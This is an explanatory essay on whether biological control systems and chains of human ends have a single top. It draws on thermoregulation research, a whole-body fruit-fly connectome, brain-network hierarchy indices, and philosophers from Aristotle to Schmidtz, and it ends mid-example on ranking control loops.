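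Heat also acts on the water loop. In *Body-Temperature Modification of Osmotically Induced Vasopressin Secretion and Thirst in Humans* (1995), Takamata and colleagues infused seven healthy people with a 3% salt solution for two hours to study how a higher core temperature changes thirst and vasopressin secretion. In a 2012 review, Takamata concludes that heat strengthens both responses.

Heat causes the brain to release vasopressin before sweating has used up much water. The loop then begins to save water at a concentration that it would otherwise tolerate, as it would with a lower reference. This is better evidence for a shift in reference than a stronger response, which could mean only that the loop has become more sensitive. Sharif-Naeini, Ciura and Bourque (2008), in *TRPV1 Gene Required for Thermosensory Transduction and Anticipatory Secretion from Vasopressin Neurons*, traced this early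 release to a gene that the vasopressin neurons need to respond to heat.

Each loop therefore shifts the point at which the other acts, and neither ranks above the other in setting references. Whether such a pair settles depends on how strongly each loop affects the other.

Because both concentrated blood and low blood volume inhibit sweating, Takamata instead suggests that the body gives water balance priority over temperature. If so, the priority is a matter of degree, since enough heat makes up for the dehydration. In the equation above, a person who has lost 2% of body weight sweats as much at 39 °C as a well-hydrated person does at 38 °C. The benefit to water balance is also uncertain. Bourque (2008) noted that researchers had yet to establish how much reduced sweating and panting help to regulate the concentration of body fluids.

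### The case for hierarchy

Herbert Simon gave the best-known argument that evolution favours hierarchy. In 1962 he imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable units of ten parts and combines them, while the other adds parts one at a time to a watch that falls apart whenever he is interrupted. If each watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part, the first completes about 90% of the ten-part units at the first attempt. The second completes a watch in only about one attempt in 23,000.

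Simon concluded that complex natural systems consist of units within units, each working almost independently of the others. Bich and Bechtel accept this as a useful assumption about how production mechanisms fit together, but they distinguish this nesting from control. A cell is part of the liver, whereas the pancreas controls the liver without containing it. A body can therefore be a hierarchy of parts and a heterarchy of controllers. Simon's argument even gives some support to local control, because a unit that depended on a distant controller for everything would not be stable on its own.

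Pattee also described control in living things as hierarchical for most of his career, and with good reason. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction, but the reaction doesn't change the enzyme, so each link between a controller and what it controls has a higher and a lower end. Bich and Bechtel accept this point and call such links locally hierarchical. The whole network need not be hierarchical, though, because one-way links can form a ring, as McCulloch's inhibitory links do.

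Temperature control provides more direct evidence of hierarchy. Damage to the preoptic area, a region at the base of the brain, severely impairs automatic responses to heat and cold. In 1978 Evelyn Satinoff argued that higher brain areas coordinate and adjust lower ones, which can still work if the higher ones fail. This arrangement resembles Brooks's layers, and here piecemeal evolution would produce a hierarchy.

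But the preoptic area is at most a local top. Rats with this damage could still respond to heat and cold through their behaviour, so other parts of the brain must also sense temperature and act on it. Kanosue and colleagues later argued that the preoptic area itself consists of separate groups of neurons, each controlling its own response without connections to the others. According to Bich and Bechtel, the hypothalamus as a whole also has separate clusters of neurons for eating and drinking, sleep, stress and reproduction, which exchange signals but have no central executive.

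### Is survival the top?

Bechtel and Bich nevertheless call self-maintenance the "ultimate norm" of living systems, and Bich, Mossio and Soto describe stable blood glucose as a means to the more fundamental goal of staying alive. Both descriptions seem to put a single goal back at the top.

Bechtel and Bich deny that living bodies have a top controller, a part that could direct or overrule all the others: "No one control mechanism is in charge". Survival can be a result that the controllers produce together, although none of them senses it or compares it with a reference value.

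Body temperature may work like this on a smaller scale. The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky argues that separate loops, each with its own threshold, together produce a balance without a stored set point. If sweating starts above 37.2 °C and shivering below 36.6 °C, the temperature will tend to stay between the two. An observer might conclude that the body is aiming for 36.9 °C, though no part of it represents that number. Kanosue and colleagues accept that there are several independent loops but object to the word "balance", because a temperature can reach a balance even when nothing regulates it. Survival differs from temperature in that no known loop senses it.

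Survival might still be at the top of the means-end order, if the body keeps its temperature and glucose steady for the sake of staying alive. Bodies give up steadiness when a change is useful, which supports this view. Camels in the desert let their temperature rise to nearly 41 °C by day and fall as low as 34.2 °C at night, and many animals run a fever when infected. If a constant temperature were a terminal end, these changes would be failures of control.

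However, controllers can keep working when their effects become harmful. In type 1 diabetes, the alpha cells release glucagon even though the extra glucose endangers the animal. A monkey stops pressing a lever for juice once it no longer wants juice, but alpha cells have no similar way to stop when glucagon no longer helps the animal survive. They do what usually helped the animal's ancestors survive, but they don't seek survival itself.

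Bechtel and Bich base the norm on each controller's dependence on the organism, not on the controller's own goal. The organism builds, feeds and repairs its controllers, so a controller that ruins the organism also destroys itself. Brooks's modules, by contrast, would last just as long if their robot never explored anything. Living controllers' dependence on the organism is a good reason to judge them by whether it survives. But there can be one highest standard without one controller in charge of the others, and the standard's existence does not show that any part of the body works to meet it.

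Survival may not be the only standard, either. Evolution also favours controllers that help an organism to reproduce, and reproduction can conflict with survival. Pacific salmon stop eating on their way to the spawning grounds and die soon after they breed. Bechtel and Bich could reply that they define living things partly by their membership in lineages of self-maintaining organisms. In that case, the salmon's controllers help to maintain the lineage, even though doing so kills the salmon.

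## Does the wiring of a nervous system have a top?

Experiments on sweating or blood glucose reveal one link between controllers at a time. A connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and the synapses between them, shows many links at once, so it is a natural place to look for a controller above all the others. The best connectome of a complex animal, a fruit fly, has no obvious top. It can't rule one out, because it shows which neurons connect and how heavily, but not which can override which.

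### A map of one fly

Earlier fly connectomes covered either the brain or the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of the spinal cord. Bates, Phelps, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped both in a single adult female. They cut her nervous system into 7,010 slices about 45 nanometres thick, imaged them with an electron microscope, and used software to trace roughly 160,000 neurons from slice to slice. Over about three and a half years, 155 people corrected the software's mistakes.

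The map includes the neurons that connect the nervous system to the rest of the body. Sensory neurons carry signals from the skin, joints, gut and other parts. Effector neurons drive muscles, release hormones or act on internal organs.

Most sensory neurons reach effector neurons only through other neurons, so counting direct connections would miss most of their effect. Bates and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each neuron influences every other one by any route. In their model, a neuron's activity depends on its inputs and on any outside stimulation:

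τ dr/dt = −r + Wr + s

Here r is the list of all the neurons' activities, s is 1 for each stimulated neuron and 0 for the rest, and τ sets the speed. W holds the strengths of the connections. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is the number of synapses j makes on i, divided by the total number of input synapses on i. The researchers dropped connections with fewer than five synapses and scaled the strengths down so that activity could not grow without limit. If the stimulation stays on, the activity settles at

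r = s + Ws + W²s + W³s + …

The first term is the stimulation, the second is its effect across one connection, the third is its effect across two, and so on. The sum covers every route, including those that go round loops. The "adjusted influence" is the logarithm of the target's final activity, with 24 added to keep the scores from being negative.

Suppose a touch neuron makes 10 of an interneuron's 200 input synapses, and the interneuron makes 20 of a motor neuron's 100, so the connection strengths are 0.05 and 0.2. If there is no other route and we ignore the scaling, the motor neuron's activity settles at 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.6, and adding 24 gives an adjusted influence of 19.4. Each extra point of adjusted influence means about 2.7 times as much activity. In the fly, the most common adjusted influence was 20 for neurons with a direct connection and 5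 for neurons without one.

### Local loops

Most groups of effector neurons receive their strongest sensory influence from their own part of the body. Bates and colleagues compared 14 body parts and found that influence scores were clearly higher when the sensors and effectors belonged to the same part than in the 182 pairings of different parts. For example, the motor neurons of the pharynx, or throat, are influenced most by the pharynx's own sensors. Swallowing changes what those sensors detect, so the circuit closes through the body, like McCulloch's dromes. Sensors in the crop, where the fly stores food, also influence these motor neurons and might slow feeding if the crop fills too quickly.

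Such circuits are good candidates for control loops, but the scores show only that a circuit is closed, and a closed circuit could just as well amplify a disturbance.

In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, Anita Devineni, a biologist who did not take part in the study, says that organs are "basically controlling themselves". That may be right, but the map does not establish it, because a strong score means only that a sensor is well placed to affect a muscle. Bates and colleagues write that their scores cannot replace experiments and that no particular score guarantees an important interaction. The Transmitter also notes that researchers have found mismatches between wiring and function in flies and roundworms.

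### Clusters of behaviour

Neurons that run between the brain and the nerve cord coordinate the local loops. The fly has 1,316 descending neurons, which run from the brain to the cord, and 1,849 ascending neurons, which run the other way. The descending neurons outnumber the 1,031 effector neurons, though a small number might be enough if they only carried commands from the brain. Descending and ascending neurons both make many output synapses in the brain and in the cord, so the direction a neuron runs is a poor guide to whether it carries commands.

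Bates and colleagues sorted these neurons into 17 clusters based on their direct connections, and linked 13 of the clusters to behaviours such as walking, feeding, grooming and egg-laying. The other four mainly handle touch and other senses. The threat-response cluster, for instance, contains most of the neurons that earlier experiments had tied to escape. It receives signals from cells that detect looming objects, and it influences the wings, the legs and cells that release hormones. Earlier work had established a function for only 9.3% of all ascending and descending neurons, so most of the labels are informed guesses.

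Some clusters influence others strongly:

- Walking and threat response both influence the control of posture.
- Reproduction influences the control of internal organs.
- Flight steering and head orienting influence each other.

The researchers compare this pattern to Brooks's subsumption architecture, in which newer layers can replace or block the signals of older ones. They suggest that the need to walk or escape overrides posture, much as Pathplan's headings overrode Wander's in the 1986 robot. The comparison fits in one respect, because the fly's local loops, like Brooks's lower layers, seem able to do useful work without instructions from above.

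Bates and colleagues write of a "subsumption hierarchy", but "hierarchy" fits less well than "subsumption", because they also write that the modules "essentially supervise each other". The overriding wires between Brooks's layers formed no cycle, but flight steering and head orienting form one because they influence each other. A network that contains a cycle cannot be a strict hierarchy of influence, though some of its links can still run mainly one way.

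However, circuits can influence each other in a cycle without overriding each other in a cycle. Turning the head changes what the fly sees, so the steering and head-orienting circuits may only be exchanging information about their movements. The cycle could also come from grouping neurons into clusters. Some neurons labelled "flight steering" might affect some labelled "head orienting", while different neurons in the two clusters carry influence back. Grouping also made the cow barn's "warmth" and "clean air" seem to override each other.

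The one-way links also depend on how the results are presented. Every cluster has a score for its influence on every other, but the researchers' summary diagram shows only the strongest 15% or so. If, to use invented scores, walking influenced posture at 26 and posture influenced walking at 25, the link would appear one-way with a cut-off of 25.5 but mutual with a cut-off of 24.5. Any cut-off can hide the weaker direction of a mutual link in this way.

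The posture cluster is also a weak basis for a ranking. Bates and colleagues call it the most heterogeneous of the 17 clusters, with neurons involved in landing, take-off, walking and wing vibration. If some of its neurons help the fly walk or escape, it isn't surprising that the walking and threat-response clusters influence it.

### Recruiting or suppressing

The biggest obstacle to finding an override order is that the score treats every connection as positive, so it is the same whether one neuron excites another or inhibits it. In the earlier example, the motor neuron's score would still be 19.4 if the interneuron were inhibitory and the touch stopped the movement.

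In one of the study's example circuits, a descending neuron called DNp38, in the threat-response cluster, receives signals about touch and about vibrations of the antennae. It is positioned to tighten opposing muscles in all the legs, which would stiffen the fly's stance. It also excites a neuron in the walking cluster, and that neuron inhibits another that starts walking. The threat-response cluster therefore activates a member of the walking cluster, and the fly probably stops walking as a result.

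Bates and colleagues worked out the signs in this circuit from their predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. They left signs out of the overall score partly because the effects of some chemicals, such as glutamate and dopamine, are uncertain. An inhibitory neuron can also promote a movement by pausing or by silencing another inhibitory neuron.

The map is also incomplete. The researchers identified the neurons on both sides of only 18% of the synapses, compared with 35–44% in other fly connectomes. The relative numbers of synapses between known cell types agreed well with those other maps, which makes the low percentage less of a problem. But gaps that affect some cells more than others could distort the scores. The score also counts only synapses, so it leaves out the effects of hormones.

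Experimenters could establish an override order by activating two clusters at once, seeing which behaviour the animal performs, and repeating the test with other pairs. This would be close to the experiment McCulloch imagined with rats, except that the experimenters would control the circuits as well as the options.

### Changing a loop by changing its sensor

Influence also differs from reference-setting, because a neuron can excite a muscle, block a movement or carry information without changing the value that any control loop works to bring about. However, the map suggests one way neurons might shift a reference.

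The descending neuron DNge104 receives signals from touch sensors all over the body and sends inhibition back to touch sensors in the same places. A touch on the head or thorax could therefore reduce the signals from the rest of the body and make the touch stand out. Bates and colleagues write that altering a sensor's signal in a feedback system can change the "effective set point".

Suppose a loop bends a leg joint until its sensor reads 30°. If inhibition reduces the sensor's signal to three quarters of its normal size, the joint has to bend to 40° before the sensor reads 30°, since 0.75 × 40 = 30. The loop still compares the signal with the same value, but the joint settles at 40° instead of 30°.

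One control loop could therefore shift another's effective reference by acting on its sensor. This is a general point about feedback, and the study did not measure such a shift in the touch circuit. An experiment to detect one would need to alter the inhibition and record where the limb or organ settled.

The study also proposes a link between water balance and effort, somewhat like the effect of dehydration on sweating in people. A descending neuron called DNg27, which receives signals from neurons that respond to thirst, can increase wing power and trigger the release of a hormone that mobilizes energy. Hard flight uses up water, so thirst may change how hard the fly flies. The wiring does not show whether thirst would do this by setting a new reference value, weakening the response or blocking it.

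### Are the learning and navigation centres in charge?

Bates and colleagues also divided the brain and cord into 13 large networks, a number they chose because it gave a useful level of detail. Ten had more than the median influence on at least one group of effector neurons. Of the other three, one surrounds the central complex, the fly's navigation centre, and two are the left and right olfactory networks, which contain most of the mushroom body, a centre for learning. These three also receive little input from the other networks.

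The researchers propose that these networks supervise behaviour without directly causing most of it. In one of their examples, pain sensors in the legs activate dopamine neurons that train part of the mushroom body to respond to odours with no bad associations. That part can inhibit a neuron that makes the fly walk backwards from something harmful. A safe odour could therefore suppress a retreat, just as the rat's frontal cortex suppresses an outdated fear.

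But weak influence on the muscles cannot by itself show that a network supervises anything. The score falls with each additional connection, so a real top controller could score poorly. The distillation column's cascade, in which composition commands temperature and temperature commands flow, illustrates this. Suppose each controller had an influence of 0.2 on the next part of the chain:

| Controller | Steps to the valve | Effect on the valve | Adjusted influence |
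|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 1 | 0.2 | 22.4 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.04 | 20.8 |
| Composition | 3 | 0.008 | 19.2 |

The controller at the top of the reference-setting order has the lowest score. A part that has nothing to do with the valve would score even lower, so a low score could mean either that a part controls the valve indirectly or that it doesn't control it at all. Rachel Wilson, who co-led the study, told The Transmitter that it is "kind of a mystery" how the fly's cognitive regions affect behaviour so much through such weak connections.

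The method may partly explain why the olfactory networks' influence looks weak. The software found an average of only about 37 output connections for each Kenyon cell, a major cell type of the mushroom body, whereas an earlier map had about 200.

Better evidence for supervision comes from studying particular circuits and the effects of damage. Bates and colleagues report that, in earlier research, disrupting the central complex or mushroom body had limited and specific effects on behaviour. This fits the idea that these centres guide some activities but are not necessary for all of them.

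The central complex even contains something close to a reference, a goal direction that it continuously compares with the fly's heading. The new map shows that one type of cell making this comparison connects to descending neurons that probably steer flight. If the fly drifts off course, the circuit can turn it back.

The steering circuits also influence the central complex, the fly's navigation centre. Two descending neurons that affect the wing-steering muscles also excite an ascending neuron, which passes a copy of the steering signal to the central complex. This can update the fly's sense of direction before the turn is complete. So the central complex may set a course for the steering circuits, but it relies on them for information. Nothing in the wiring suggests that it sets the goals for feeding or egg-laying.

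### Layers without a ranking

Other research on brain wiring asks a broader question, whether it has layers at all. Pathak, Menon and Sinha (2023), in *A hierarchy index for networks in the brain*, call a network hierarchical if its parts fall into a sequence of levels with unusually many links between neighbouring levels. Their index is

H = (1/L) Σ [A_ij − (k_i^in × k_j^out)/L]

where the sum covers every pair of parts i and j in neighbouring levels. L is the total number of links. A_ij is 1 if a link runs from j to i and 0 if not, k_i^in is the number of links that i receives, and k_j^out is the number that j sends. The term after the minus sign is the number of links to expect by chance, so H is the share of links between neighbouring levels in excess of chance.

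A computer program searches for the arrangement with the highest H. It moves parts between levels, merges and splits levels, and swaps their order, usually keeping the changes that raise H. It can't try every arrangement, because there are more than 10^193 ways to sort 200 brain regions into ten levels.

| Nervous system | Parts in the map | Levels found | Most links needed to get from one part to another |
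|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | 266 regions | 16 | 8 |
| Human | 188 regions | 12 | 4 |
| Roundworm | 279 neurons | 12 | 7 |

Other human brains had between 11 and 14 levels. In all three species, many links skip levels, so the longest trip takes fewer links than there are levels. The parts also form modules, groups with dense internal connections, and each module has its own short sequence of levels. In the published version, Pathak and colleagues (2024) describe a weak order among the modules "rather than a dominant global hierarchy".

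This is good evidence that brains have layers, but not that they have a top. A sequence has two ends, and the index doesn't identify either as the top. In the worm, one end consists mostly of sensory neurons and the other mostly of motor neurons, and neither group is in charge of the animal. In the macaque, both ends lie in the frontal lobe. The human map does not record the direction of the links.

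McCulloch's three-way choice shows the difference between layers and ranks. His hierarchy and his circle differ only in the direction of the link between A and C. In the best arrangement of either network, two of the three links join neighbouring levels, compared with 4/3 expected by chance. The index is therefore (2 − 4/3)/3 = 2/9 for both. It ignores the direction of links, so it cannot distinguish a circle from a ranking.

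### A heterarchy in the neocortex?

The neocortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, is the usual example of a hierarchical system. In the conventional account of vision, signals pass through a series of regions that respond first to edges, then to contours, and finally to whole objects. Anatomists tell "higher" regions from "lower" ones by which cell layers their connections join. Upward signals typically run from layer 3 of one region to layer 4 of the next, and downward signals from layer 6 to layer 1.

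In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) argue that the neocortex is a heterarchy. They accept that connections run up and down between levels, but point to others that don't fit a single chain. Regions at different levels receive input from the senses through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, so they can work at the same time. Columns, small vertical groups of neurons that repeat across the neocortex, also connect to other columns at the same level. And as far as anyone knows, every column sends signals to parts of the brain that control movement, so a region can act without waiting for the top of the chain.

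Connections between the primary areas for vision, hearing and touch can look like downward connections, but they run in both directions. The usual anatomical rule would therefore rank each area above the other. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that these connections are not hierarchical at all, which is more plausible than a literal circular hierarchy.

They use "heterarchy" to mean a mixture of hierarchical and non-hierarchical connections. This is broader than either of the two senses used so far, although the separate outputs to movement centres resemble several controllers acting on one mechanism. When columns in two visual regions both send signals to the centre that moves the eyes, neither region's signals have to pass through the other region.

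They also propose a different purpose for the upward and downward links. In their theory, every column learns models of whole objects by combining sensory input with the movement of its sensor. A lower column might represent a logo while a higher one represents the mug it is printed on. The links between them record that the logo is part of the mug. This is a hierarchy of parts, like Simon's watches, and the region that represents the mug need not control the region that represents the logo.

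Columns that are sensing the same object can identify it by "voting". If several fingertips touch a mug, each column's input alone may not be enough to identify it. Links between the columns rule out the objects that don't fit all the evidence, and the columns reach the same answer without a central decision-maker.

Researchers have documented the main pathways in several mammals, but these explanations of them are less well established. The idea that even the first visual area models whole objects remains a proposal. The dispute is also mostly about how the neocortex recognizes things, and a region that recognizes a whole face does not necessarily set goals for one that detects edges. Hawkins and colleagues take most of their examples from early sensory areas and expect the same principles to hold elsewhere. Their review therefore adds little about the frontal cortex, which is a more likely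 place to find a top controller.

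## Must every chain of means end in something sought for its own sake?

The means-end order describes which goals an animal pursues for the sake of other goals. We can't determine it from the wiring of a fly or the layers of the neocortex. Philosophers have debated whether this order has a top since Aristotle argued that desire would be empty unless we wanted something for its own sake. He was probably right that a person needs at least one terminal end to have a reason to do anything. But a terminal end can also be a means to something else, so a chain of means need not stop there, and it can run in a circle.

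Two ends can each serve the other. A gardener, for example, may look after her health partly so that she can work, and work partly because digging keeps her healthy.

### The regress argument

The argument comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. He begins with ends that serve other ends. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves strategy, so the general's end, victory, ranks above a good bridle. He then argues that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain".

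A chain of this kind can take three shapes:

- **It stops.** The gardener sharpens her spade in order to dig, digs in order to grow roses, and grows roses because she loves them.
- **It never ends.** She wants each thing for the sake of another, and no end comes up twice.
- **It returns to its start.** She keeps healthy in order to work, and works in order to keep healthy.

Aristotle's sentence mentions only the first two. But nobody with a finite number of ends can have the second kind of chain, which continues forever without repeating. If the gardener has ten ends, the eleventh entry in any chain must repeat an earlier one. Real people have finitely many ends, so their chains must either stop or circle back.

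It is also unclear why an endless chain would make desire empty, since someone with an endless list of wants could still satisfy them one after another. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence Nicomachean Ethics I.2.1094a18–22*, agrees that the claim looks false, but defends it as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. Anscombe, in *Intention*, criticises Aristotle's proof but accepts part of his view, arguing that some chains of reasons must exist if people act intentionally at all.

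Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that a chain has to stop. Aristotle himself thought that we choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue both for themselves, because we would choose them even if nothing came of them, and for the sake of happiness. A chain can therefore reach something we want for its own sake and continue past it. The chain has to contain such a thing to keep desire from being empty, but that thing need not come last.

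### One stopping place or many?

Even if every chain stops, it doesn't follow that all chains stop at the same end. Reeve, in notes on the *Ethics*, compares this mistake to inferring that all boys love the same girl because each boy loves a girl. The gardener may sharpen her spade for the sake of her roses and buy a train ticket to see her sister. If she wants neither the roses nor the visit for the sake of anything else, she has two terminal ends, and McCulloch's circle would have three.

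Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle made this mistake, and where. *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift* (Green) reports that some find it in the opening lines of the book and others in the sentence about empty desire. *Aristotle on the Best Good* (Vranas, 2005) points out that the second passage is a conditional: if there is an end for which we want everything else, and if we don't choose everything for the sake of something else, then that end is the best good. The mistake arises only if Aristotle uses the second condition to prove the first, as some commentators think he does.

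A few pages later, Aristotle allows that there may be more than one end of action. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* (2020) takes this to mean that each branching tree of purposes has one highest good, but there may be several trees.

Aristotle's case for a single highest end rests on a separate claim, that we always choose happiness for itself and never for anything else. By happiness he means a complete life of activity done well, and it is hard to say what such a life would be a means to. If the gardener cheers herself up before meeting a customer, that is not a counterexample, because she is only using a good mood as a means.

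### Ends that change with their means

The American philosopher John Dewey rejected the idea of a fixed end with means arranged beneath it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, which draws on his *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he thought it irrational to fix an end before finding out what the means will require and what achieving the end will lead to. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to span it is narrow and her balance is poor, so she decides the lake isn't so attractive after all.

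The gardener might similarly decide to get fit enough to run a marathon, then learn that the training would leave her too tired to dig. She settles for being able to work all day without back pain. Once she is that healthy, she can take on a larger garden, so her health becomes a means to something new.

In the first of these changes, her work limits how much health she aims for. This is closer to the reference-setting order than to the means-end order, and it does not make health a means to gardening. The second change creates a means-end link, but she can still want health for itself.

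Dewey had another reason for calling ends means. In a text reprinted in 1964, he wrote that a man's idea of health is "a means for directing action". This is true of the idea, but the gardener's idea of health can guide her even if she doesn't want health itself for the sake of anything else.

Dewey also accepted that every deliberation reaches "the brute act of holding something dear", which the person doesn't question at the time but may question later. So each deliberation can stop at something even if they don't all stop at the same thing. Inferring one permanent ultimate end from this would repeat the mistake about the boys and the girl.

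Richardson (1998), in *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, concludes that Dewey never satisfactorily settled what role final ends should play. Garver, reviewing an earlier book by Richardson, says that Dewey rejected ultimate ends partly for a practical reason, which was that he thought belief in them contributed to fanaticism. That is a good reason to keep one's ends open to question, but the gardener can do that and still pursue gardening for its own sake.

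### Reasons for choosing an end

Means and circumstances may change our ends, but Richardson (1994) argues in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* that we can also choose them for reasons. One method is to make a vague end more specific. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), proposes choosing the version that best fits all one's other ends. "Being healthy" could mean running marathons, living to ninety or digging without pain. The gardener has reason to choose the last, because it fits her work. She can then make her work more specific too, perhaps by giving up heavy lifting.

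Neither end comes first, and each helps define the other. Deliberation has to stop at some point, but Richardson holds that it need not stop at any particular end. In a passage that Garver quotes, Richardson writes that "the sovereign deliberator" declares it closed, "not some ultimate principle". However, a person must already have ends before they can be fitted together, and a miser's ends may fit together as well as a gardener's.

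In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) separates the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it. As a teenager, a gardener may have wanted a career without wanting any particular one. Schmidtz calls this aim a "maieutic" end, after the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by acquiring other ends. She chose gardening to settle on a career, and once she had settled, she no longer had that aim. If she now gardens because she loves it, gardening is a terminal end that she chose for a further reason.

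Schmidtz then joins such ends into a circle. In the gardener's case it would run as follows:

1. She needs to survive in order to garden.
2. She gardens for its own sake, but she chose gardening in order to settle on a career.
3. Settling on a career was a way of finding something to live for.
4. Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive, and so improves her chances of surviving.

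He considers this circle harmless because its links are factual claims that could be false. For example, having a career might do nothing for her will to live. He compares the survival instinct to a launching pad because it gets a person's other ends started but need not keep supporting them.

This is not a cycle in the means-end order, though, because the second step switches from gardening to choosing gardening. If we name these separately, as we had to with the barn's controllers, the chain is a line. Choosing gardening led to a career, which gave her something to live for, which helps her survive, which lets her garden, and she gardens for its own sake. Schmidtz does show that a person could have reasons for adopting every one of her ends, including survival. He adds that this makes ends rational "as choices, not as ends per se". Someone who lives to collect bottle tops could give the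 same series of reasons for choosing that end.

### A circle with nothing to pass round

A true circle of means faces a more serious objection. Suppose the gardener cared about her health only because it let her work, and about her work only because it kept her healthy. Korsgaard, in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, treats means as "conditioned" goods, whose value depends on the end they serve. On this view, health would have to get its value from work and work from health, so neither would have a source of value.

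Adding dates makes the problem clearer. Good health in March lets her work in April, and working in April keeps her healthy in May. The circular relation is then a sequence of events that ends when she dies. Her last stretch of good health leads to no more work, so by her own standards it is worthless. The work before it served only that stretch of health, so it was worthless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step back to the present.

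Someone could still work to eat and eat to work for forty years out of habit. The objection is compatible with her never stopping, but it implies that she would have no reason to continue rather than stop.

The usual answer is that each member of the circle may also be an end in itself. The test for this resembles the one for the monkey and its lever. According to Richardson (1992), in *Degrees of Finality and the Highest Good in Aristotle*, a person seeks a thing for itself only if she would still welcome it if nothing further came of it. The gardener can apply this test by asking herself two questions, setting aside other uses of health, such as playing with her grandchildren.

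| Would she want to be healthy if she could never garden again? | Would she garden if it did nothing for her health? | Terminal ends in the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Health and gardening |
| Yes | No | Health |
| No | Yes | Gardening |
| No | No | None |

The objection succeeds only in the last case. Dewey, whom McDonald quotes, measured how much people value an end by the care they give to its means. But that care would not show which case applies to her, because she might look after her health just as carefully whether she wanted it for itself or for her work.

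Wanting something for its own sake can make it a better means. A gardener who enjoys digging will probably dig more and get fitter than one who digs for exercise. Schmidtz suggests that people might be healthier if they ate broccoli for the taste rather than for their health. Dewey similarly argued in *Educational Values* that pupils who have never enjoyed arithmetic for its own sake will get less out of it as a tool.

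### Final ends without intrinsic value

The objection also seems to assume that value must start in something that has it independently of everything else. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, shows why this goes too far by separating two contrasts that philosophers often conflate. Final and instrumental goods differ in how we value them, which matches the contrast between terminal and instrumental ends. Intrinsic and extrinsic goods differ in whether their value comes from themselves or from another source.

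According to Korsgaard, even if gardening is good only because the gardener enjoys it, it doesn't follow that she gardens only as a means to enjoyment. Enjoyment may be a condition of gardening's value without being its purpose, and the gardener might refuse a pill that gave her the same pleasure indoors.

According to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, philosophers traditionally saw no real difference between final and intrinsic value. But a gardener could value a spade for its own sake because her grandmother once used it. An identical spade from a shop would not have this value for her, so the value does not come from the spade's internal properties.

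The gardener's two ends can therefore both be final even if neither is intrinsically good. Gardening might be worth doing for its own sake only while she is well enough to do it without constant pain. Her health would then be both a means to gardening and a condition of its value.

A second regress may arise here, over whether such conditions must lead back to something unconditionally good. Kant thought they must, and that only a good will qualifies. But even if he was right, the gardener doesn't garden for the sake of a good will, because a source of value is different from an aim. Richardson finds the idea of an ultimate end as the source of all value mainly in the Stoics and Neoplatonists, and argues that for Aristotle the ultimate end guides action instead.

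### Which end is higher?

Even when a chain of means forms a circle, wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means are still different reasons to pursue it. If the gardener wants health both for itself and for her work, she has two reasons to look after it. When she retires, she still has the first reason but no longer has the second.

She seeks health for the sake of gardening and gardening for the sake of health, so each is higher than the other in the means-end order and the ranking disappears. Aristotle called an end "final without qualification" only if we never seek it for the sake of anything else, so neither health nor gardening qualifies for her.

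An end outside the circle could still rank above both, just as one can prefer a fourth option to three that form a circle of choices. If she seeks health and work partly for the sake of happiness, and happiness for nothing further, the order again has a highest end. Richardson suggests that Aristotle's ends may be layered in this way. We would seek virtue, honour and pleasure for themselves and for the sake of contemplation, and all four for the sake of happiness. A requirement of mutual support would limit how we pursue the first three.

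Such a highest end need not be what makes the other ends good. The philosopher Charles Taylor, quoted by Garver, writes that a good life is good partly because it includes contemplation, so contemplation does not become good only by being part of that life. On this view, the gardener's life is happy partly because she is healthy and gardens, but her happiness provides no ranking between health and gardening.

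She can still choose between health and work when they conflict. She stays in bed when she has a fever, but goes out with a mild cold to cover the roses before a frost. She puts health first in one case and work first in the second, but both times she wants each partly for itself and partly for the sake of the other.

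## Can ends be told from means when loops set each other's references?

A gardener who works to stay healthy and stays healthy to work has two ends that serve each other. Control loops can be related in a similar way when each shifts the other's reference. A map of such loops can still show that one group adjusts another, but it cannot rank the loops within a group that adjust each other. An experimenter who can change the loops' settings can also measure how much each loop depends on the other.

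Such a map shows the reference-setting order, which can differ from the means-end order, as it did when a battery loop turned down a thermostat. The map can therefore only suggest which ends are terminal and which are instrumental. A reference that no other loop shifts may be a terminal end, and one that another loop sets entirely may be an instrumental end.

### Drawing the arrows

The map has an arrow from each loop to every loop whose reference it shifts. In Powers's perceptual control theory, all the arrows point down. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) lists nine levels, from the intensity of a sensation at the bottom to "system concepts" at the top.

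If the arrows form no cycle, a ranking always exists. Because the number of loops is finite, following the arrows backwards from any loop must lead to one that no other loop adjusts. That loop goes at the top of the ranking. After removing it and its arrows, we repeat the process with the remaining loops to find the next in the ranking. Every loop then ranks below all the loops that adjust it. If the arrows form a cycle, no such ranking exists, because each loop in the cycle would have to rank above itself.

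Loops can still be partly ordered when some of them form a cycle. Two loops belong to the same group, called a strongly connected component, if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other loops. Suppose E adjusts A, A and B adjust each other, B adjusts C, and C adjusts D.

| Loop | Other loops it can reach | Other loops that can reach it | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | A, B, C, D | None | E |
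| A | B, C, D | B, E | A and B |
| B | A, C, D | A, E | A and B |
| C | D | A, B, E | C |
| D | None | A, B, C, E | D |

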